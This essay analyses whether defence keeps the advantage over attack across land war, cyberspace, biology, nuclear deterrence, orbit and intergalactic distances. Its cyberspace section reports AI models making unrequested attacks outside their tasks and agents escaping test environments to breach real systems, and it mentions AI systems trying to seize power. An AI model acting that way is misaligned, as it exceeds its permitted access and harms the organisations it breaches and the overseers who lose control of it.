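The essay *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* argues that the more value a new weapon threatens, the more its potential victims can afford to spend on defending against it. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy that owned it would buy any effective protection that cost less than the carrier.

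O'Keefe's 2024 reply to Tabarrok, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, argues that deaths do not measure the offence-defence balance. An advantage for attackers should lead to more wars, while an advantage for defenders should make wars longer, so either could raise the death rate. O'Keefe would rather look at how much territory groups control. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together control about 30 per cent of the world's land, and he is 99 per cent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 per cent.

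The objection to using deaths as a measure is convincing, and Fearon's figures support it, since average battle deaths fell by three quarters just when wars became more decisive. O'Keefe's own measure is not much better, because farming, writing and railways let governments rule larger areas, and a state can grow because it is rich or well organised even if k never changes.

If Tabarrok is right, his conclusion weakens MacAskill's argument about the stars as well as the case for fearing new weapons. Attackers who face an excellent defence have strong reason to spend money on getting past it, just as the navy has reason to protect its carrier. If these pressures keep returning the balance to the middle, it will never reach the extreme defence-dominance that MacAskill's argument requires.

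Distance may be an exception, because no competitor can take it away. According to figures Fearon cites, 59 of 67 wars between states since 1815 were between neighbours or countries separated by less than 150 miles of water. Neighbours also have more to quarrel about, so distance doesn't explain the whole pattern. The protection it gives can also change. As transport grew cheaper from the sixteenth century until about 1900, European states fought far more wars outside Europe.

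### How the balance changes with scale

Cheaper weapons can change the balance between offence and defence even if nobody invents a new kind. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a model of a ground invasion to show why.

A defender has to guard N places along a border, and does not know where the attack will come, so it divides its force D equally among them. An attacker with a force of A chooses where to strike. No more than M soldiers can usefully fight at any one place, because they would get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. Defenders have a local advantage: to break through, the attacker must lose B soldiers for every defender at that place. It therefore fills as many places as it can up to the limit. If it sends aᵢ soldiers to place i, the number who get through altogether is

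S = Σ max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N))

The paper's example has ten places and a B of two. Each place can hold at most 10,000 soldiers. If both sides have 10,000 soldiers, the defender has 1,000 at each place. The attacker sends its whole army to one place, loses 2,000 soldiers and gets 8,000 through. The table repeats this calculation as both armies grow.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each place | Attackers who get through | Attackers needed to get 10,000 through |
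|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 28,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 50,000 |
| 45,000 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 | No number is enough |

At first, growth helps the attacker, who can fill a second place and then a third while the defenders are still thin everywhere. Later there are enough defenders at every place to stop the largest force that could fit there. The last column gives the defence ratio. To get 10,000 men through, the attacker needs 1.4 times the defender's numbers when the defender has 10,000 soldiers, 0.9 times when it has 20,000, and 2.2 times when it has 45,000. At 50,000 the ratio is infinite, because no attacking force is large enough. A holder with a short enough border could be safe from an aggressor of any size, as long as the limit on crowding holds.

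The model leaves out reinforcements and treats every place as identical, although in the paper's analysis relaxing such assumptions did not remove the basic pattern. The paper's example is the Normandy landings of 1944, when Allied deception made the German army spread out across many plausible beaches. If both armies had been far larger, the Germans could have defended all of those beaches comfortably, whereas with far smaller armies the Allies might have been unable to land enough men to achieve anything inland.

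The pattern depends above all on whether defenders can fill every gap, and sometimes they can't. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. About 4 per cent of the missiles get through, so if the attacker sends 100, about four hit the ship. If the attacker sends 1,000 and the ship fires 2,000 interceptors, about 40 hit. To reverse this, the defenders would need something close to a solid wall of interceptors, and the authors doubt that a ship could put one up without its interceptors hitting each other. In such a case, growth on both sides helps the attacker however large the two forces become.

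### If nothing is left to invent

If past defensive advantages ended because of new inventions, the balance between offence and defence at technological maturity should last. MacAskill adds that change would slow well before then, as fewer discoveries remain to be made.

The castle fits best of the cases above. Napoleon's army fits badly because its main novelty was citizens' willingness to fight for a nation. A mature civilisation might know every form of government and every method of recruiting soldiers, but its members could still change their minds about what was worth dying for.

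The end of invention would not fix the scale of conflict either. Garfinkel and Dafoe list three ways in which technology shifts the balance between offence and defence: it can create a new form of conflict, change the character of an old one, or change how much each side can put into it. Technological maturity would end only the first two. Holders could go on building factories and weapons for as long as they had unused matter and energy, and the balance could keep shifting until they stopped building. This growth would eventually make a star system safer if defending it is like guarding a border, but more dangerous if defending it is more like shooting down missiles.

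Even if the balance between attack and defence became permanently fixed, it might not favour defence enough to preserve the first distribution. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in a single slot. The comparison is a reason to expect change to end, but not to expect the final balance to favour defence. Van Evera observes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so the past offers some support for a final ratio above one. But a final ratio of three would leave the late group permanently vulnerable, because it needs nine to withstand both its neighbours together. If the final balance favoured attack, the strongest holder could absorb the others one by one and might then remain a hegemon permanently.

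Attack could also gain the advantage before technology matures. MacAskill expects advanced AI to bring many new technologies within years or decades. Even a short period of attack advantage can matter, as it did in Italy after 1494. O'Keefe argues, about AI systems that might try to seize power from humanity, that a conquered group is not helped if its conqueror later has trouble expanding. Whoever has a temporary advantage also has a reason to attack before it ends.

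The risk of conquest accumulates each time the balance swings towards attack. If it swings five times before maturity, and each swing gives a holder a one in ten chance of being conquered, the holder has a 59 per cent chance of still owning its share at maturity. These figures are invented, and the nineteenth century shows that periods favouring attack can pass without a general war. Fearon suggests that European leaders after 1815 may have been careful because they had seen what a mass army could do.

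Early events could still have permanent effects despite swings of this kind, but the first allocation would include whatever the last successful aggressor had taken. Someone hoping to influence the distant future would therefore have to worry about who gained temporary military advantages during the transition, as well as who reached which star first.

It is also hard to know when technology has matured. An engineer in 1440 could have pointed to about ninety years in which castle design had barely changed, but within a lifetime French guns were knocking castles down. European governments before 1914 did not foresee the deadlock that machine guns and wire would bring. Garfinkel and Dafoe warned, in an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, that attempts to forecast changes in the offence-defence balance have often failed.

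A long period without a disruptive invention is weaker evidence that defence will keep its advantage than it seems. Under one crude rule, an observer who knows only that T years have passed without such an invention should put the chance of another t years without one at T/(T + t). That chance is one half for a second century after the first, and about one in a thousand for another billion years after the first million. A civilisation with a complete and well-tested physics could make a much better estimate, because it could rule out whole classes of weapon, but it would still have to search an enormous number of ways to combine the parts that physics allows.

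MacAskill's argument doesn't require anyone to know that no better weapon is possible. If none is possible, a holder is safe from one whether or not it knows that. But a holder that suspected one more discovery was possible would keep looking for it, and its neighbours would have to keep looking too, because they couldn't see what it had found.

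## Attack and defence in cyberspace, biology, nuclear war and orbit

A holder can lose what it has without an army crossing its border if someone takes over its computers, infects its people, threatens its cities or shuts it out of space. MacAskill's third step requires defence to have the advantage in all of these domains, so a high k on land is not enough. The balance between attack and defence differs enormously between domains. Breaking some ciphers by brute force would take the lifetime energy of billions of stars, while a missile can destroy a satellite that costs several times as much.

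### Cyberspace

Cryptography gives defenders the largest known advantage in any kind of conflict. An attacker who wants to read an encrypted message can try to guess the key, but each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. Moving to 256 bits squares the number of keys and takes the defender very little extra computation.

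Physics limits any attempt to find a 256-bit key by trying every possibility. An ordinary computer must use a minimum amount of energy each time it erases a bit, and that minimum falls with temperature. Even at three degrees above absolute zero, just counting through every 256-bit key would use about as much energy as 30 billion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes. This gives the defender an advantage on the scale MacAskill's argument requires, and technological maturity would not obviously end it.

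The calculation has gaps. A quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of steps to search for a key, which would leave a 256-bit key about as strong as a 128-bit one is today. A computer that never erased anything could avoid the energy limit. Large quantum computers would also break most of the methods that strangers now use to agree on a key, and the replacements depend on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but have not proved to be. Only the one-time pad is provably unbreakable, and it needs a secret random key as long as all the messages the two sides will ever send combined.

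Attackers rarely try to break the cipher, because the software around it is full of mistakes. Formal verification removes many of these mistakes by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly twenty person-years. An American military research programme later ran seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave testers control of one part of the on-board computer. The testers could not extend their control to the parts that flew the aircraft.

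A proof that software meets its specification does not rule out every attack. The chips may not behave as their makers describe, the specification may be wrong, and an attacker can bribe someone who knows the password. But if AI systems learned to write such proofs cheaply, defenders could replace most of the world's vulnerable code. That is the best reason to expect software to favour defence in the long run.

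Recent news is mostly about attack. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that AI models' results on its hacking tasks were ahead of the earlier trend. In September, according to The Next Web, the institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

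Over the summer, OpenAI's agents also breached real systems when they escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forethought, 2026). OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Forethought's article also warns that the leading AI companies are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state.

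None of this measures k, because a model that finds a flaw for an intruder can also find it for the owner. The results of 2026 fit the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, which favours attackers, but they would look much the same if defenders never gained the advantage later. Much depends on how quickly owners install fixes. If intruders can exploit a new flaw within a day and owners take a month to fix it, faster discovery hurts the owners, however good their own tools are. A mature civilisation could presumably repair its machines as fast as anyone could attack them.

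### Biology

Attackers probably have the advantage in biology today, because an engineered pathogen could spread by itself while defenders have to protect almost everybody. Covid-19 showed how slow the response can be. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but Western regulators did not authorise a vaccine until December, by which time more than 1.5 million people had died.

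Earlier detection can recover some of the lost time. If infections double every four days, an outbreak detected twenty days earlier is one thirty-second of the size. Hospitals notice a new disease only when enough patients fall ill. Laboratories that routinely sequence all the genetic material in sewage could notice it sooner, without knowing in advance what to look for.

Defenders also don't have to prevent every infection. If each case infects R others on average, the epidemic shrinks once protective measures block more than

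1 − 1/R

of the transmissions. That is two thirds for an R of 3 and 90 per cent for an R of 10. Independent measures multiply. Suppose air filters, good masks and germ-killing lamps each cut transmission by 60 per cent. Together they let through 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, which is enough to stop an airborne disease with an R of 15. Vaccines have to match a particular germ, but a filter removes particles whatever their genes. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, recommended protective equipment and early detection along these lines in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022).

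The long-run balance between attack and defence is much harder to guess in biology than in cryptography, because biology has no known equivalent of adding another bit to a key. Physical barriers would help defenders. People in separate habitats with their own filtered air would be difficult to infect all at once, and settlers of other planets might live like that anyway. But nobody knows how dangerous deliberately designed pathogens could become, and the barriers would have to be built before an attack. Today, billions of people share unfiltered air in offices, schools and trains.

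### Nuclear weapons and the second strike

Destroying a country with nuclear weapons is easy. The essay *Colder Wars* lists four things that made a surprise attack tempting in the early Cold War: missiles could hit every target at once, each missile would be devastating, nothing could stop them, and the victim would have little warning. A government that expected a war therefore had a strong reason to attack first.

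Submarines and hardened silos changed this by giving each side a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Suppose a surprise attack destroys nine tenths of a country's 460 missiles. The remaining 46 could still wreck the aggressor's cities, so a sane enemy leaves the country alone. Its people are still unprotected, and destroying it would still cost a tiny fraction of what it would have to spend to prevent its destruction.

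MacAskill counts this as defence-dominance, but deterrence, unlike a fortress, works only if the victim can tell who attacked. According to *Colder Wars*, it is usually clear who launched a nuclear attack, because satellites track missiles from launch and the isotopes in fallout vary by producer.

Nuclear deterrence can also fail by accident. *Offensive Dominance in Space* (Goodman, 2024) describes how American warning systems showed a Soviet missile attack in November 1979 because somebody had used an exercise tape by mistake. Unlike a wall, a retaliatory force can start the war it is meant to prevent if its warning system is faulty. If the chance of an accidental war were only one in 100,000 a year, the peace would have an even chance of lasting about 70,000 years, which is far short of the billion years in the opening example.

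The ability to launch a second strike also does not protect everything a nuclear-armed state owns. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Britain and Russia fought back with conventional forces. A threat to destroy a country over a few islands is hard to believe, so small conquests remain possible and can add up.

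The ability to strike second may not last either. It requires some weapons to survive a first strike, which today depends mostly on submarines staying hidden. Better sensors might find them. Their owner could respond by spreading its weapons more widely, perhaps across a planetary system, but no law of physics guarantees that hiding will always be easier than searching.

### What a missile shield would change

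A working missile shield would replace the threat of retaliation with protection. The United States has wanted one for decades, and President Trump ordered the current programme, Golden Dome, in January 2025. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces it back about 35 years to Brilliant Pebbles, a scheme for satellites that would each carry their own sensors and a vehicle to strike enemy missiles. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, which supports the programme, says that existing US homeland defences could cope only with a small attack from North Korea or Iran.

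The hardest problem for space-based missile defence is that few interceptors are within reach of a launch at any moment. They have only minutes to hit a missile while its engine is still burning, and satellites can't hover over the launch site. Suppose, for illustration, that one interceptor in 500 is close enough and that each missile requires two. Stopping ten missiles launched together would then take 10,000 interceptors. Critics cited in Space.com's *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome* say that defending against ten missiles might take tens of thousands of satellites. Estimates of the programme's total cost in the same article range from $175 billion to $3.6 trillion.

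Naval Gazing (2025), a military blog, attributes the problem of interceptors being out of position to the laws of physics. It adds that each missile hit would now destroy fewer warheads on average. In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union had about 6,400 warheads on 1,400 land-based missiles, or 4.6 per missile. In 2022, Russia had 1,185 on 306, or 3.9 per missile. The one big change in the shield's favour is cheaper launch.

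Nobody has shown that the space-based interceptor system works. The U.S. Space Force announced twenty agreements with twelve companies, worth up to $3.2 billion in total, and promised a first demonstration by 2028 (*Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*, 2026).

A leaky shield could be worse than none, because it is most useful to a country that has just launched a surprise attack. If the country with 460 missiles fires first, an enemy shield that stops 40 hardly matters, because 420 still get through. If the enemy fires first and destroys nine tenths of the missiles, only 46 are left for retaliation, and six get through the shield. An enemy that thought it could survive six might risk striking first.

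To restore the old retaliation of 46, the country needs 86 missiles to survive, so it has to start with 860. The 40 interceptors therefore require it to build 400 more missiles. It could do the same much more cheaply by hiding the new missiles at sea, where 45 would be enough if nine tenths survived. A shield therefore looks strong only against a rival whose weapons are easy to find.

In *Missile Defense Reimagined*, Deaile considers how three founders of deterrence theory might have judged Golden Dome and concludes that it may give limited protection against small hostile states but could undermine the mutual vulnerability on which peace between the largest powers depends. The Cipher Brief's *The Golden Dome Missile Defense Plan and a New Arms Race* likewise warns that interceptors in space revive the fear of a first strike. Supporters can point to the text of Trump's order, which also aims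 to guarantee America's own second strike. Shielding the country and guaranteeing a second strike are compatible aims, but a rival cannot verify that the shield will only ever serve the second.

The order in which holders get shields matters more for the distribution of resources than whether a shield is possible. If all of them had excellent shields, each could ignore the others' threats, and defence would then have the advantage in nuclear war. But a holder that had an excellent shield twenty years before anyone else could use those years to take what it wanted.

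### Satellites as targets

Orbit looks like the hardest place to defend. Goodman, an officer in the US Space Force, gives three reasons why attack is gaining there: weapons have become much cheaper than their targets, spacecraft can move more freely, and better tracking has made them impossible to hide. In 2008 the United States spent between $40 million and $60 million to shoot down one of its own broken spy satellites, which was worth hundreds of millions. Even on cautious assumptions, Goodman puts the ratio of attack cost to target cost at one to four. A set of 24 new GPS satellites, the minimum for reliable worldwide navigation, would cost about $11.9 billion, while an experimenter jammed a drone's GPS at close range with a $420 radio.

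Those ratios are not quite k, because they compare the price of a weapon with the price of its target, not with what the owner spent on protecting it. The 2008 satellite had no defences. A parked car is worth far more than the brick that breaks its window, but we can infer little from this about the cost of protecting cars. Goodman also uses "offense dominant" in a mild sense, meaning that attack is easier than usual, though perhaps still harder than defence.

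Townsend accepts that a single satellite is nearly impossible to defend. It follows a predictable path, armour leaves less room for instruments, and moving it out of danger may leave it unable to do its job. By the end of its life, its technology may be more than twenty years old. But armies mostly want information from space, and they can get it from many satellites. About 500 were working in 2008 and more than 2,200 in December 2019. A signal can switch to another satellite in moments, and an attacker who jams or destroys the wrong one may bring a neutral country into the war.

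Using many small satellites instead of one large one can shift the cost advantage from the attacker to the defender. For example, a hypothetical network of 1,000 satellites, at $1 million each, works as long as 800 survive. An attacker whose weapons cost $10 million each has to spend about $2 billion to destroy 201 of them, and the owner can replace those for about $200 million. If the owner relied on a single $400 million satellite, the attacker could destroy it with one $10 million weapon.

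The two officers disagree most about cheap rockets. The cost of launching a kilogram into low orbit from the United States fell from $11,600 in 2004 to $1,500 by 2018, by Goodman's figures, and annual launches worldwide rose from 50 in 2000 to 182 in 2022. Townsend expects cheaper launches to put many more satellites in orbit and help defenders. Goodman objects that a rocket that can replace a lost satellite can also carry a weapon, and a rival can't tell which it will carry. He has the same worry about repair craft. In 2021 a Chinese satellite attached itself to a dead one and towed it away, which could have been debris removal or practice for an attack.

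Townsend's argument is stronger for communications and photography, where a thousand small satellites can share the work, but Goodman is right about missions that need a few large satellites. Satellites that warn of missile attack are the most worrying example, because even Townsend calls them irreplaceable for now. Their main protection is that an attack on them would look like the start of a nuclear war.

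Recent events do not settle the dispute. On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed that America already has weapons in orbit, and the next month a Russian satellite spent several days close to one owned by the American arm of the Finnish company ICEYE. Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (*The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, 2026) think strategists have worried too much about a single devastating blow and should prepare for attrition, which the side that can keep launching would win. If they are right, the balance between attack and defence in space depends above all on who can reach orbit.

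### Closing the way to orbit

SpaceX could soon give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, once its Starship rocket is flying regularly, according to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026). Townsend's mildly favourable verdict on defence assumed that a threatened country could buy services from a neutral commercial market. Little of that market would exist if its enemy owned nearly every rocket.

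Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, ask whether a leader could turn such an advantage into a monopoly. Industry in space could eventually outgrow industry on Earth, where waste heat limits growth, and some orbits offer five to seven times as much usable sunlight per square metre as the ground. A country that kept everyone else out of space might eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning complete domination without effective opposition. Stone and colleagues note that the political scientist Everett Dolman argued in 2002 that control of Earth orbit brings dominance on the ground.

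A leader could occupy the best orbits and lunar sites without using force, but this would add only $49 billion to $73 billion to the cost of a rival's $1 trillion presence in space. That would hinder the rival without keeping it out. Interceptors that destroyed rockets during launch would be far more effective. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system to attempt this would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, or $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over twenty years. Golden Dome, which would need similar hardware, might cost about $1.2 trillion over the same period.

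Gravity gives an advantage to whoever is already in orbit, because a rival's rockets have to climb slowly and visibly from a few known places. If each rocket meets an average of seven independent hits, any of which would destroy it, about one in 1,100 gets through by luck. Doubling the average to fourteen squares that probability, to about one in 1.2 million.

This calculation, which favours the leader, assumes that the interceptors never run out. Each can be used only once, so a rival could send up cheap decoys until none remained in position. Stone and colleagues also expect rivals to shoot at the interceptors or threaten war on Earth, and their cost estimate covers only today's fixed launch sites. If a country launched from ships, the leader would have to watch the oceans as well. The podcast adds jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on the leader's launch sites to these threats.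 FPRI (2025) had already observed that cheap launches make interceptors practical but don't stop America's adversaries from being able to attack them.

Stone and colleagues put the probability of a decisive advantage at about 5 per cent. They give about 85 per cent to a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still close, and 10 per cent to space reflecting the balance of power on Earth. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. These forecasts are judgements. A nuclear-armed rival facing permanent exclusion would have an unusually strong motive to fight early.

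The interceptors are also hard to fit into Jervis's categories, because they defend one country's position in space by attacking whatever anyone else tries to send there. A high k in orbit could therefore protect a monopoly just as well as a division among many holders.

### Does strength in one domain make up for weakness in another?

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, a policy of speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as better vaccines and more secure software. He has also argued that if attack has the advantage in one domain, this need not be a disaster, because other domains can compensate for it. Cannons made castles much less useful for defence, for example, but he says it is unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favours attack more than it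 did a thousand years ago.

Strong defence in one domain does not protect against attack in another, so an attacker needs only one domain where defence is weak. A secure computer, for example, will not stop an epidemic. And if nuclear weapons count as part of physical warfare, attack has surely gained a great deal on defence since the age of castles, at least when the attacker's aim is destruction.

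Both views can be right about different attacks. An invader might have to blind a country's satellites, then disable its networks and finally take the ground. If the defence ratios for these stages are 0.25, 2 and 20, and the country spends ten units defending against each, the invader has to spend 2.5, 20 and 200 units. That is 222.5 units against the defender's 30, an overall ratio of about 7.4, even though satellites are almost indefensible. Buterin's rule holds here because the attacker has to complete every stage.

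Suppose the numbers stay the same, but a holder could lose everything through any one of invasion (k = 20), an epidemic (k = 2) or an intruder who seizes its automated army (k = 0.25). The enemy then chooses the intrusion, which takes 2.5 units, and the overall ratio falls from 7.4 to 0.08.

The holder can improve on this by moving money to where it is weakest, but not by much.

| | Attacker must win in every domain | Attacker needs only one |
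|---|---|---|
| **Cost of a successful attack** | k₁D₁ + k₂D₂ + k₃D₃ | The smallest of k₁D₁, k₂D₂ and k₃D₃ |
| **Best overall ratio the holder can reach** | The largest k | 1/(1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + 1/k₃) |
| **Result in the example** | 20 | 0.22 |

The formula in the right-hand column always gives a number below the smallest k. With ratios of 1,000, 100 and 9, the best overall ratio is about 8.2. The late group, which needs a ratio of nine, would fall just short even though it was almost invulnerable in two domains.

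Which rule applies depends on what the weak domain lets an attacker do. Losing satellites weakens a country but doesn't let anyone take it over, so strong ground forces can compensate. An attacker who kills a population with disease still has to occupy the land, and automated defences might keep working after their owners die. However, an attacker who wanted only to destroy the holder could stop after the epidemic, so one weak domain would be enough.

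Threats of retaliation can cover some gaps. FPRI advised the United States to state openly that a nuclear attack on its satellites would invite retaliation, which amounts to guarding a weak domain with a strong one. This works less well for computer intrusions and epidemics, since the victim may never learn who was responsible. Holders can also shift their exposure. Computers in orbit are out of reach of an ordinary burglar, but they are open to physical attack, a danger Parrack discusses in Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?*

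An attacker needs only one route in, and this matters most in cyberspace, because a good intrusion takes control of things instead of breaking them. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, published by Forethought in October 2026, Stefan Torges argues that soldiers who could refuse a corrupt order have long been a safeguard in armies. As machines replace them, control may become concentrated at one point at the top, and a single hack could turn a decisive share of the force against its own side. An invader would then gain the defender's weapons as well as its territory, so the defender's spending on arms would help the invader.

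Torges suggests containment, which nuclear states already use, so that one failure can't spread to everything. If a holder runs its whole force on one system with a 10 per cent chance of falling to an intruder, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. If it divides the force among ten systems that fail independently, each with the same chance of falling, the intruder captures more than half of them only about once in 7,000 attempts. The intruder has to win many times, and Buterin's rule applies again.

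The ten systems have to be truly different, though, because an intruder who finds a flaw in a shared component can take all ten at once. A group with a thousand star systems might find identical software much cheaper to write and maintain than a thousand separate versions, but using it everywhere would give an enemy one way into all of them.

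## War between stars and between galaxies

Distance is the one defence that new technology cannot remove, and the distances between stars are far greater than those on any battlefield so far. Light takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) analyses a war fought across the longer distance. The podcast host Rob Wiblin presented the same analysis in a 2026 video. Millidge warns that he is not a physicist and could be wrong about specific points, and several of his numbers need correcting.

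Millidge imagines the Milky Way under attack from Andromeda. Each galaxy is home to a civilisation that can use the energy of the whole galaxy (type III on the Kardashev scale). Both civilisations have reached technological maturity, and their resources are within a factor of ten of each other. Nothing travels faster than light. The defenders are as capable as the attackers and have prepared for a possible attack. Millidge leaves out hacking, spying, propaganda and alliances, though he expects cyber warfare to favour defenders in the long run.

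He concludes that, on these assumptions, attackers would have to use far more mass and energy to destroy the defenders than the defenders would use to survive. A war could last for millions or even billions of years and would leave both sides with fewer resources.

### How distance protects a target

Let L be the distance, c the speed of light and β the weapon's speed as a fraction of c. Defenders who see the launch have

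warning time = (L/c)(1/β − 1)

before the weapon arrives, because light from the launch gets there first. A laser beam has a β of 1, so it gives no warning at all.

Distance also makes the attacker's information old. Light from the target takes L/c to reach the attacker, and a laser beam takes as long again to travel back. The targeting lag, the time between that light leaving the target and the weapon arriving, is therefore 2L/c. If the target makes an unpredictable change of Δv to its velocity at the start of the lag, it can be anywhere within roughly

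r = Δv × 2L/c

of the place where the attacker expects it. The table uses a change of one kilometre per second, about the speed of a fast rifle bullet. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and a light-hour is somewhat more than the distance from the Sun to Jupiter.

| | 1 light-hour (within a planetary system) | 4.2 light-years (nearest star) | 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) |
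|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning of a weapon at 0.9c** | 7 minutes | 5.6 months | 278,000 years |
| **Warning of a weapon at 0.99c** | 36 seconds | 15 days | 25,000 years |
| **Targeting lag of a laser** | 2 hours | 8.4 years | 5 million years |
| **Distance a target can stray after a change of 1 km/s** | 7,200 km | 1.8 AU | 17 light-years |

The bottom row ignores gravity, which would bend the target's path, so it gives only a sense of scale. Near the Sun, a sphere 17 light-years in radius contains about eighty stars.

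### Lasers

Millidge expects the stars of a mature galaxy to have Dyson swarms, masses of collectors that capture most of a star's energy. Each swarm could power a laser, and lasers across the galaxy could time their beams to hit a single spot in another galaxy at once. He puts their combined power at 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. Civilians would use much the same equipment to send power between stars, so having it would not reveal the owner's intentions. In Jervis's terms, offensive and defensive forces would look alike.

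Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which lasers of 10³⁵ watts could supply in 2.5 milliseconds. Millidge gives 10 microseconds, and Wiblin also puts the time in microseconds. Both times are too short, but the error hardly matters because light needs 43 milliseconds to cross the planet.

A mistake about the size of the lasers matters more. Every beam spreads as it travels, and a laser of wavelength λ and aperture D (the width of the array that emits the light) makes a spot of radius

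r = 1.22 λL/D

With infrared light of one micrometre, a spot 300 kilometres in radius in Andromeda requires an aperture of about 96 million kilometres, or 0.64 AU. Millidge thought that apertures thousands of kilometres across would be enough, but at 3,000 kilometres the spot would be almost ten million kilometres in radius. His own figure for telescopes implies roughly the right answer. He says that an instrument able to pick out one kilometre in Andromeda would be about 100 AU wide, and the same optics govern a laser, so a spot 300 times larger needs about a third of an AU. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous web critique, caught the error but overcorrected, proposing an aperture of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which would focus the beam to a spot between 30 and 300 metres in radius.

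An array 0.64 AU wide would fit on a Dyson swarm the size of the Earth's orbit. It would be far harder to build than Millidge suggests, because all its lasers would have to stay in step to within a fraction of a wavelength. The array would also have to be nearly solid, because gaps would scatter most of its power outside the main beam. A telescope, by contrast, can consist of small mirrors with huge gaps between them.

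Millidge underestimates the requirements for focusing his lasers on so small a spot, but an attacker could use a much larger one. If 10³⁵ watts fell on a circle with a radius of one AU, the light there would be about a billion times as intense as sunlight at the Earth, enough to boil away the oceans in under a minute. An aperture of only 190 kilometres could keep the light within that circle.

Aiming is also difficult. The formula for a target's movement applies to errors in measuring its velocity too, so over a lag of five million years, an error of one millimetre per second puts a star about one AU from where the attacker expects it. To hit it with a 300-kilometre spot, the attacker would need to know its velocity to two billionths of a metre per second and account for every passing star that might pull it off course. Millidge assumes that a mature civilisation could predict the paths of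 stars and planets well enough, which is at least believable with the wider beam.

The defenders can respond by living in habitats that move. A habitat that changed its velocity by one metre per second in a random direction every thousand years would be about 0.7 light-years from its predicted position after five million years. If its engines expelled exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, a billion years of these changes would use about 3 per cent of its mass. The attacker could spread its beam to cover every place the habitat might be, but if the habitat had changed its velocity by one kilometre per second, the beam's full 10³⁵ watts would then be only about a thousandth as intense as sunlight at the Earth.

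Sweeping a narrow beam back and forth works better, though it is slow. Vaporising one square metre of ice one metre thick takes roughly three billion joules. To do that across the whole disc of the Milky Way, the attacker's lasers would have to fire for about 670 million years. Ten metres of ice on each habitat would raise this to nearly seven billion years. The attacker has to fire at all the empty space between habitats, while the defenders have to armour only the habitats themselves. This difference is the best support for Millidge's view of lasers.

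His suggestion that defenders shelter behind a black hole is much weaker, and the critique is right on this point. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is about 25 million kilometres across and would swallow a beam that came straight at it. But its gravity also bends light, so an attacker who knew about the shelter could aim slightly to one side and the beam would curve round to hit the defenders.

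### Relativistic kill vehicles

A relativistic kill vehicle is a guided projectile that moves at a large fraction of the speed of light. It carries no explosive, because each kilogram moving at 0.9c already has as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT. Its advantage over a laser is that it can observe targets and steer during flight, so moving is not enough to keep a habitat safe. Millidge expects such projectiles to leave Andromeda aimed only at a broad region, map the Milky Way during the last ten thousand to a hundred thousand years of flight, and then choose targets and steer towards them.

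In return, the defenders get time. How much depends on how far away the projectile is when they notice it, and its makers will keep it as cold and dark as they can. If the defenders see it a thousand light-years away, they have about 110 years, but at one light-hour they have seven minutes. Millidge proposes radar outposts far outside the galaxy, where a fast, solid object would stand out because almost nothing else is there.

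He also proposes minefields of dust. At 0.9c, a one-milligram grain hits with the energy of 28 tonnes of TNT. A screen with one such grain per square metre, wide enough to cover a planetary system out to 100 AU, would have about three quarters of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Screening the galaxy's whole disc would take the mass of 350,000 Suns, and stray motions would slowly disperse either screen.

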